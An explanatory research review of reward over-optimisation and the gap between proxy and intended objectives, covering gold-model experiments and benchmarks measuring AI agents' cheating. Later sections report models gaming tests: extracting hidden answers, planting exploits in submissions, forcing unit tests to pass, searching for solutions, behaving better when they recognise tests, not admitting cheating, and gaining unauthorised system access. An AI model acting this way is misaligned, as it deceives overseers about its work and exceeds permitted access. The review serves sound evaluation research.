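Maier and colleagues define the objective satisfaction assumption as the belief that a trained model exactly minimises its specified objective over the full range of real situations, so that no possible function would score lower. They argue that the assumption almost surely fails, because networks have limited capacity, data are finite and training stops early. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimisation, either by stopping training with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

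It is implausible that a large model satisfies the assumption exactly. The convex version of a shallow network does not contradict this, because it gives an exact minimum only for the training sample. But few useful guarantees need the assumption to hold exactly. The bounds that hold for every policy do not use it, and a δ of 0.001 hardly weakens the 2ε bound.

Their recommendation also conflicts with treating every departure from the objective as a failure. Early stopping deliberately increases δ, and restricting capacity increases approximation error. Both can help if the specified objective is flawed, but a smaller network may not be safer in other respects. Maier and colleagues themselves say that networks favour simple shortcuts partly because these free capacity for other features, which suggests that a network with less capacity might rely on shortcuts more.

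The size of δ does not determine whether falling short of the best proxy value raises or lowers the intended value. In the earlier example on the unit square, the proxy value is 3a + b and the intended value is 3a − b. Stopping 0.67 short of the best proxy value raised the intended value from 2 to 2.67. But a policy with a = 0.78 and b = 1 has the same shortfall, and its intended value is only 1.33.

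## How large is the gap in experiments where both objectives can be measured?

Tracking the proxy gap during training requires measuring the intended objective at every stage, and human judgement is too slow and expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a strong "gold" reward model. This model labels the comparisons used to train a weaker proxy, and it can also score any response the optimised policy produces.

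Their experiment had four steps:

1. A base policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of prompts.
2. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, marked the response it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. The researchers trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimised against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores.

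They shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, just as a large gold model is too complex for a small proxy to capture. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same comparison, treating people as a very large reward model that developers imitate with a smaller one.

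One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose again to 0.55. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this, and the smooth curves below are averages over many prompts.

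### Two formulas for the gold score

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. In both formulas, α sets the early rise and β sets the later decline. The table shows values calculated from the formulas using illustrative constants.

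| | Best-of-N, α = 1, β = 0.25 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 16 | 55 |

For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000 (a KL of about 6), and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (a KL of about 10). The reinforcement learning formula has less support at small distances. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, and the researchers say it probably fails there.

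### Proxy size, data and method

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as proxies grew. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but the constants followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much new data improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same data four times did not improve it.

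Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes and found that size had little effect on over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same proxy gap.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when gold scores were plotted against proxy scores. KL can show how far optimization has gone within one method, but it is a poor scale for comparing methods because a policy can also increase KL through changes that affect neither reward.

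In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping and left a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage and the same constants throughout, the predicted gold score rises by βd ln k. With β = 0.5, d = 2.72 and k = 4, the increase is 1.9. The calculation assumes that distances add up across stages, and it can't hold for arbitrarily large k because the predicted gain grows without limit.

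### What the formulas leave unexplained

Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so their laws predict the gold score but not the gap between the two scores.

Gao and colleagues had no derivation of the decline in the gold score. The average gold score would keep rising if the gold score and the proxy's error were independent and normally distributed. The measured gold scores fell, so these conditions cannot both have held. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, but they did not test this explanation separately.

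### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues addressed the dependence on data. Their model has a large universe of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. The learner sees M comparisons between pairs that someone chose without knowing the rewards. For any policy whose KL divergence from an uninformed base policy is at most K, they prove that

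gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The part with K is the square-root bound from the section on trusted policies. The part with M follows from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are candidates for the current prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws or an average response, and the expected value of that choice is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

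Suppose σ = 1 and p = 0.01. The data limit the gain to 2.26 with 600 comparisons and to 4.17 with 300,000. Doubling the limit of 4.17 would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ comparisons. If K is 4, the KL budget limits the gain to 2.83, which is tighter than the data limit with 300,000 comparisons but not with 600.

Aouad and colleagues also show that some policies come close to the upper bound. These policies take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair and choose the best candidate that the budget allows. As K and p√M grow, their gain comes within a factor of √2 of the bound, but the difference is larger at realistic sizes. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, such a policy ranks 774 responses, of which about eight are candidates for a given prompt. The best of the eight averages 1.4, a third of the upper bound of 4.17.

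### A plateau or a fall?

The paper recommends that the KL budget K grow in step with ln(pM), because a larger budget risks over-optimisation. Each tenfold increase in data would then support 2.3 more units of KL. But the theorem predicts only that the upper limit on the gold reward stops rising. A policy could stay at that limit, so the theorem does not imply that the gold reward will fall.

With the constructed proxy, expected gold reward cannot fall as K rises. The proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons (the posterior mean). For every policy that uses only those comparisons, expected proxy reward therefore equals expected gold reward, and the average proxy gap is zero. Raising K gives the optimiser more policies to choose from, so the highest expected proxy reward cannot fall, and the expected gold reward equals it.

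Optimisation can lower the intended value only if the proxy has some other kind of error. In the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, option P had an estimate of 3 and a posterior mean of 0.6, while option Q had an estimate of 2 and a posterior mean of 1.6. A policy that chooses evenly between them has an expected intended value of 1.1. Optimising the raw estimates selects P and lowers this to 0.6, while optimising the posterior means selects Q and raises it to 1.6. Networks trained on comparisons are not guaranteed to produce posterior means, especially for unusual responses.

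### The 2026 experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, they paired 600 responses from a fixed policy into 300 comparisons, then trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave best-of-N the highest average gold reward. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the responses as an ideal policy under a KL penalty would.

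A straight line relating the peak gain to a function of M was fitted for each of the ten settings. The table shows R², the share of variance explained, for four of them. In the noisy settings, random errors changed 33.6% of the labels.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
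| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten settings, R² for √(log M) was 0.97 to 0.99 with exact labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 with noisy ones. The results are good evidence that gains grow far more slowly with data than √M.

The fits are weak evidence for √(log M) over log M. The ten values of M in the main fit were evenly spaced in √(log M), and over that range a straight line in √(log M) explains about 99.8% of the variation in log M, so any data that fit one will nearly fit the other. For the smallest proxy, statistical tests did not distinguish the two functions in any setting, and log M fitted slightly better when labels were noisy. With exact labels, the tests favoured √(log M) for both larger proxies. The theorem fixes the line's intercept and slope, but the fit estimated both from the data,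 so the high R² does not confirm the theorem's constants.

The design has other weaknesses:

- **More data also meant more prompts.** The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gains may come from variety as much as from the number of comparisons.
- **More data meant more training.** With one pass over the data and 600 comparisons per update, the smallest dataset gave a single update and the largest gave 500. The finding by Gao and colleagues that repeated data did not help suggests that this matters less than it might.
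- **The gold model chose N.** The peaks show what a developer could gain by knowing when to stop, which a developer without a gold model does not know.
- **The fits did not test K.** They used only the peak of each curve, so they do not show whether a larger budget would leave the gain level or reduce it.

The experiment used no human labels and did not train the policy. The gold rewards were not quite normally distributed. For four prompts the researchers examined, low scores were more spread out than high ones.

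### Training directly on preferences

Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), do not use a separate reward model. DPO trains the policy to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the base policy. The implied reward of a response is β ln(π/π₀), where β acts as the KL coefficient. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether such methods also over-optimise.

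Researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL constraint. In place of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset. With all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Models with a loose KL constraint often did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

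Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the form of their best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall in win rates is therefore more certain than its exact form.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that are absent from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the base policy, and the dataset contains two comparisons between the first and second responses, with opposite results. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two responses are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 achieve this, but so do 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, which put most of the probability on the response that was never compared. In a small simulated task with one comparison, all three methods moved probability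 to sequences absent from the data.

For DPO and SLiC, performance on the training objective, measured by how accurately the implied reward ranked pairs of responses, had little or no correlation with the win rate. Penalising length to counter DPO's known length bias changed the curves but did not remove the decline.

### Sudden changes as policies become more capable

Simulated environments don't need a gold model because researchers can write the intended reward as a formula. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxies for four environments: the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues later used, and an Atari game. They trained policies on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

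The intended reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases, the fall was sudden and came with a change in behaviour, which the researchers call a phase transition. In the traffic simulator, for example, only networks above a certain size learned the exploit described earlier, stopping a car on the slip road. Smaller networks let the car join the motorway. Policies could also lose intended reward when the researchers trained them for longer or let them choose actions more precisely.

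Most of the proxies correlated strongly and positively with the intended reward, even in cases of reward hacking. The correlation was usually lower for the trained policies than early in training, but still high. Pan and colleagues calculated each correlation from only 30 runs.

They then tested whether comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy would reveal the failures. They scored each detector by the probability that it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so random guessing would score 50%. Three detectors scored between 45% and 89% across five tasks, and each scored below 60% on at least one task. This agrees with the earlier result that small differences in actions can lead to large differences in outcomes.

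Gao and colleagues found smooth curves and almost no effect of policy size, which seems to conflict with these results. Two differences between the settings could explain this. In a simulator, a single exploit, such as stopping one car, can determine the whole result, while a language model's score is averaged over many prompts with different exploits. The language models had also learned to write before optimisation began, whereas small networks in a simulator may be unable to learn the exploit.

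### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can optimise a language model without training it, by selecting among its outputs or rewriting its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares weight changes, output selection and persistent prompts. The paper presents a theoretical framework with a worked calculation, but no new experiments on language models.

The calculation has five possible outputs, with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005 and intended rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The base policy's intended value is 0.31. Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs, scoring them 0.92 and 1. Proxy B overrates the most common output, scoring it 0.9 although its intended reward is 0. The calculation models training as unrestricted reweighting of the outputs, and prompting as reweighting along one fixed direction within a limit. The table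 gives the intended values, including a few computed here from the same formulas.

| Method | Proxy A, highest value | Proxy A, final value | Proxy B, final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting (training) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-N, up to N = 4,096 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Limited reweighting (prompting) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The limits on prompting prevent most of the decline with proxy A but don't protect against it with proxy B, because the faulty output is already common. There, best-of-2 lowers the intended value from 0.31 to 0.18 with a KL divergence of only 0.17. The order of the methods thus depends on where the proxy's errors are and where each search stops, so the paper is right not to rank the three by risk.

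Wahi also distinguishes limits on edits to a prompt's text from limits on how much the model's behaviour changes. The earlier KL bound on the average error holds whichever method changed the behaviour. But a cap on edits does not imply any particular KL divergence, since a one-line instruction can change most of a model's outputs. In a production system that Wahi describes, one revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

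### How the curves compare with the bounds

The theories in earlier sections predict several different shapes for the intended value as optimisation increases.

| Assumption | Predicted shape |
|---|---|
| Normal errors, independent of the intended reward | Keeps rising |
| Proxy equal to the posterior mean, limited comparisons | Rises, then levels off |
| Power-law errors, independent of a bounded intended reward | Rises, then falls back towards the base value |
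| Steepest ascent among occupancy measures | May rise and then fall when it reaches a face |
| Limit on KL or χ² only | Any path within the limits |

The gold-model experiments rule out the first two shapes for the proxies whose gold scores fell, but they do not show which mechanism caused the fall. The earlier measurements of reward-model scores found mostly light tails, which is evidence against power-law errors. However, errors that depend on the intended reward can produce a similar curve without heavy tails.

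The limits allow a wide range of outcomes. Best-of-8,192 has a KL of 8.0, so if both tails of the gold scores are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the average gold score can change by at most √(2 × 8.0) = 4.0 standard deviations in either direction. The upper limit is close to the 3.8 standard deviations that a perfect proxy gains when scores are normal. It therefore shows how much can be gained, but not how much of that gain an imperfect proxy loses.

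The lower limit depends heavily on what designers know about the rewards. If they know only the variance, the chi-squared bound allows a fall of 64 standard deviations. If they also know that proxy scores are normal and have a correlation of 0.9 with the gold score on the base policy's outputs, the possible fall shrinks to about 27. The earlier illustrative best-of-N curve is still 0.83 standard deviations above the base policy at this KL. A measured curve is far more informative than any of these limits, but it applies only to the proxy and the method that produced it.

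The bounds can also show where a fitted formula must fail. With the illustrative constants, the reinforcement learning formula exceeds the √(2K) limit for any KL below about 0.19. The best-of-N formula predicts a larger loss than the limit allows only above a KL of about 93, which best-of-N could not reach in practice.

### The gold model is itself a proxy

The main objection to these experiments is that they measure the gap between two models, the proxy and the gold model. The gap between the proxy and human intentions also includes the gold model's errors. Suppose the proxy gives a policy an average score of 1.5, the gold model gives it 1.2 and people give it 0.7, all on one scale. The measured gap would be 0.3, although the real gap is 0.8.

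Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation. People who label data may also prefer a response that only appears to do what they want, and a gold model trained on their labels will learn that mistake. Reward models also tend to resemble each other. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy learns to do the same from its labels, and the experiment shows no gap for that error. All the models in the 2022 experiment had the GPT-3 architecture, whereas Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different families, which may make shared errors less likely. An experiment can also overstate the gap, because a proxy of 3 million parameters may be much less accurate than anything a developer would use.

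*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports that nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation used synthetic settings. To get closer to real use, the study trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o to compare the resulting policies. The reward model agreed with 82.94% of held-out choices. This setup does not need a gold model to label the preferences, but it still uses a model to judge the policies.

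*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a reward model on human evaluators' comparisons of Reddit post summaries, then optimised a policy against it. According to Pan and colleagues, people judged the summaries to be worse when the policy over-optimised the reward model. The decline therefore also occurs with human judges, although the formulas for its size and timing come from experiments that used a model in place of people.

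## How often do current AI systems exploit the gap?

In experiments with gold models, researchers can score the intended objective at every step, but developers have no comparable measure for the systems people use. Researchers instead give these systems tests that contain loopholes and record how often the systems exploit them. The results depend heavily on how researchers score the runs, as METR (2026) found in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

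### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR measures a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another case, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same basic software for running agents.

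| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A modest change in success rates can produce a difference this large. Suppose that a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 55% of eight-hour tasks when cheating counts as failure. When cheating counts as success, the rates are 90% and 80%. If the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, the horizon is about 11 hours in the first case and 280 hours in the second. The second value lies far beyond the longest task, so it depends on extrapolating a nearly flat line.

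METR doesn't consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success gives a value outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks. The standard method comes closest to the intended objective because it counts only work done within the rules. But it may understate what the model could do, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly even though it cheated on them. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions.

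METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had already described models from several developers exploiting bugs in its scoring code. When METR asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed that they knew users would not want them.

### Flaws in the grader

A model can exploit a test only if the grader accepts bad work. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on cheating in cybersecurity tests, describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built to attack SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agent scored 100% by adding code that forced every unit test to report a pass. Its score shows how weak the grader was, but not how often models exploit it when they weren't built to do so.

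*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past incidents into eight recurring types of flaw and turns them into a checklist for benchmark designers. It also introduces BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to search a benchmark for possible exploits.

Deliberate exploits are only part of the proxy gap. In the METR study described in the first section, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. If a model passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers would accept half of those patches, the proxy gap is 40 percentage points. If 5% of the passing patches exploit the tests, exploitation accounts for only 4 of those points, and a model that never exploited the tests could still have a gap of 36 points.

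Graders also reject good work, which can hide the gap. If tests accept 15 bad patches and reject 15 good ones out of 100, the pass rate equals the true share of good patches, so the proxy gap is zero even though the tests misjudged 30 patches.

Researchers have to detect exploits before they can count them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the answers to test cases or edit the test files. The study compared three detectors: extra tests hidden from the agent, a language model that judged each solution, and a check for edited test files. The language model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests improved detection very little.

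Reported rates also depend on what counts as an exploit and which runs are included. *Every Model Cheats* cites an audit of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, which found that 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) relied on looking up published solutions or overwriting tests. The paper's own count also includes failed attempts and probing of the test infrastructure, and it flags a web search if the query names the challenge, even when the model never downloads a solution. If there were 1,000 runs in total, with 16 successful exploits and 60 failed attempts, the first rule would give 3.4% of successful runs and the second would give 7.6% of all runs.

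### CheatBench

For *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI agents for the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Most of the test environments give the agent an assignment that implies honest work and a clue that leads to a shortcut, and define an action that counts as cheating. In one, the agent designs a protein so that a manager can assess the agent's abilities. A leftover log shows where a colleague's designs are stored. Reading the log is allowed, but opening the designs counts as cheating.

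The benchmark has ten equally weighted categories. Nine measure the share of runs or tasks in which the agent cheats. The tenth, sycophancy, measures how far the agent's probability estimates move towards the user's opinion, as a share of the furthest they could move. For example, if the user hopes for a high number and the estimate rises from 60% to 64%, it has moved 4 of a possible 40 points, which gives a score of 10%.

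The table shows the overall rates of five agents and their rates in five of the categories, in per cent.

| Agent | Overall | Mathematics | Protein design | Knowledge work | Board games | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 35 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 70 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 75 | 95 | 94 | 34 | 53 |
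| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 15 |

Cheating rates differ widely between categories, which the overall rate doesn't show. More than half of Claude Opus 5.5's score comes from mathematics, where cheating means opening an archive that supposedly contains a proof. GPT-6 Astra never looked for the existing fix in the software tasks, but it cheated in every run of the category where an interviewer forbids using code for tedious calculations. Choosing different categories would change both the overall rates and the ranking.

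Many cells are also based on few runs. The writing category has 20 assignments, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated on none of them. If these were 20 independent runs, that result would be consistent with a true cheating rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

Several environments make honest success impossible, though the agent does not know this. The writing grader reports a tie only if the text nearly matches another candidate's submission, and otherwise rates it as worse. In a task about counting jigsaw pieces, the checker rejects the correct count and accepts only a planted number. The protein checker accepts only planted sequences. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected, wrote that it should not look at the colleague's work, and opened the file in its next action. These environments show whether an agent will cheat when honest work fails, but the cheating rates are a poor guide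 to tasks where honest work usually succeeds.

Phan and colleagues also added an explicit reminder to the instructions. The table gives the average score in per cent, with chess as the only game in the board-game category.

| Reminder | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 36.7 |
| To do its own work | 79.6 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 22.0 |
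| Not to cheat | 58.9 | 2.8 | 13.1 | 17.0 |

The reminder nearly eliminated GPT-6 Astra's cheating, which suggests that the model follows explicit rules much better than implied ones. Phan and colleagues argue that reading an unprotected file can be cheating even if nobody told the agent not to, because people rarely list every dishonest way to complete a task, and a job candidate would understand what an interviewer expects. The lack of an explicit rule is a weaker defence for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which still scored 58.9% after being told not to cheat. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that such instructions can sometimes manage the problem, but can have unintended consequences if worded imprecisely.

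Smaller changes in wording also had large effects. In a chess test from another group, the instructions asked agents to show that they could beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. The agents could reach a chess engine from their test environment, and it was unclear from the instructions whether they were allowed to use it. The test's designers counted any search request to the engine during a game as cheating. GPT-6 Astra made such requests in 90% of 20 games. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to ask about playing "with other players", GPT-6 Astra's rate fell to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero.

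The harness, the software through which a model runs commands and uses tools, can matter just as much. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs on average with its developer's harness and in 96.6% with a general-purpose one. GPT-6 Astra's average hardly changed, but its cheating rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games.

### Cheating in the UK's cybersecurity tests

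The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests it already used to measure hacking ability. In these tests, a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, and the rules limit which systems it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking the wrong system and probing the evaluation software for answers. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat.

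All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) reports a rate of 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the differences among the OpenAI models could be due to chance.

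AISI used a language model to flag cheating and describes its results as lower bounds, because this monitor may miss cases. The results are lower bounds only if the monitor rarely flags honest runs. If it catches 80% of cheating attempts and never flags an honest run, an observed rate of 12.6% means a true rate of about 15.8%. If it instead flags 5% of honest runs, the true rate is about 10.1%, below the observed rate. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms.

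Asking the models whether they had cheated was less reliable. They did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI also reviews the runs behind its published capability results by hand, and to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

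The rates showed no clear trend with capability. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, instead concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests. CheatBench partly supports this view. In four matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models and acted less often on the ones they found. But the pattern is uneven, since GPT-5 cheated in 95% of the writing tasks and only 5% of the protein tasks. AISI compared models closer in age and attributes the differences largely to how developers trained them. A comparison between generations cannot separate the effect of training from that of capability.

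### Gray Swan's tracker

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes a Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports reward hacking rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three of the models also appear in CheatBench.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
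|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 differs greatly from the other two models on both tests, so the difference is less likely to be due to the peculiarities of one benchmark. Which of the other two cheats more depends on the test.

With one run for each of the 25 scenarios, the lowest nonzero rate would be 4%, so the 0.8% figure must average repeated runs or partial scores. Repeated runs make the estimate more precise for those scenarios but don't test for new kinds of loophole. If a model always exploited one kind of loophole that occurs in 5% of all possible scenarios, a random sample of 25 would miss it 28% of the time.

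GPT-6.2 Astra may also have a low rate because it recognises tests and behaves better in them than elsewhere. OpenAI found more signs of this recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the safety report that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In CheatBench, however, agents that said they suspected a test cheated in 74.6% of runs, compared with 62.3% for the rest. This does not rule out that suspicion discourages cheating, because an agent that finds the planted clue has both more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat.

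Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject because worries about unsafe AI create demand for its security work. It also developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models the tracker rates. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, and the tracker ranks Nvidia's open models among the worst for reward hacking.

### Why the rates differ so much

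An agent's cheating rate is the chance that it finds a shortcut, multiplied by the chance that it takes one it has found. Suppose an agent takes 80% of the shortcuts it finds. If it finds a shortcut in 90% of runs, as it might when researchers plant clues, it cheats in 72% of runs. If it finds a shortcut in 15% of runs, as it might in an ordinary test, it cheats in 12%. The same tendency to take shortcuts could therefore produce a rate typical of CheatBench or one typical of AISI's tests.

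This cannot explain every difference, because the models' ranking also changes between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any public model on METR's coding tasks with its basic harness, but on AISI's cybersecurity tests it cheated slightly less often than GPT-5.4. The chance of taking a shortcut evidently depends on the task, the instructions and what counts as a violation.

None of these rates is therefore an upper limit on how often models cheat on other tasks. Suppose that 90% of the tasks a company gives a model resemble a test in which it cheats 0.8% of the time, and that the company knows nothing about the other 10%. The overall rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 0.8% + 10% ≈ 10.7%. Almost all of this limit comes from the unfamiliar tasks, so measuring the 0.8% more precisely would barely reduce it.

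Developers' own tests have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which AI models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking task that cannot be solved within the rules.

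### What models learn from exploitable training tasks

The rate at which a model exploits loopholes in a test does not measure the proxy gap during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, so a model that exploits loopholes in a test may have learned to do so in training. But if only 2% of its training tasks had loopholes and rewards were 0 or 1, exploitation can have added at most 2 percentage points to the training gap, even if the model exploits half of the loopholes in the test. A model could also have exploited many training tasks and still exploit few loopholes in a test that contains different ones. And an agent may pursue a high score in a new setting even if every training reward was correct, which would be goal misgeneralisation.

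Some direct evidence comes from developers' own training. Phan and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of rolling back a training run after agents learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned. The agents had also learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

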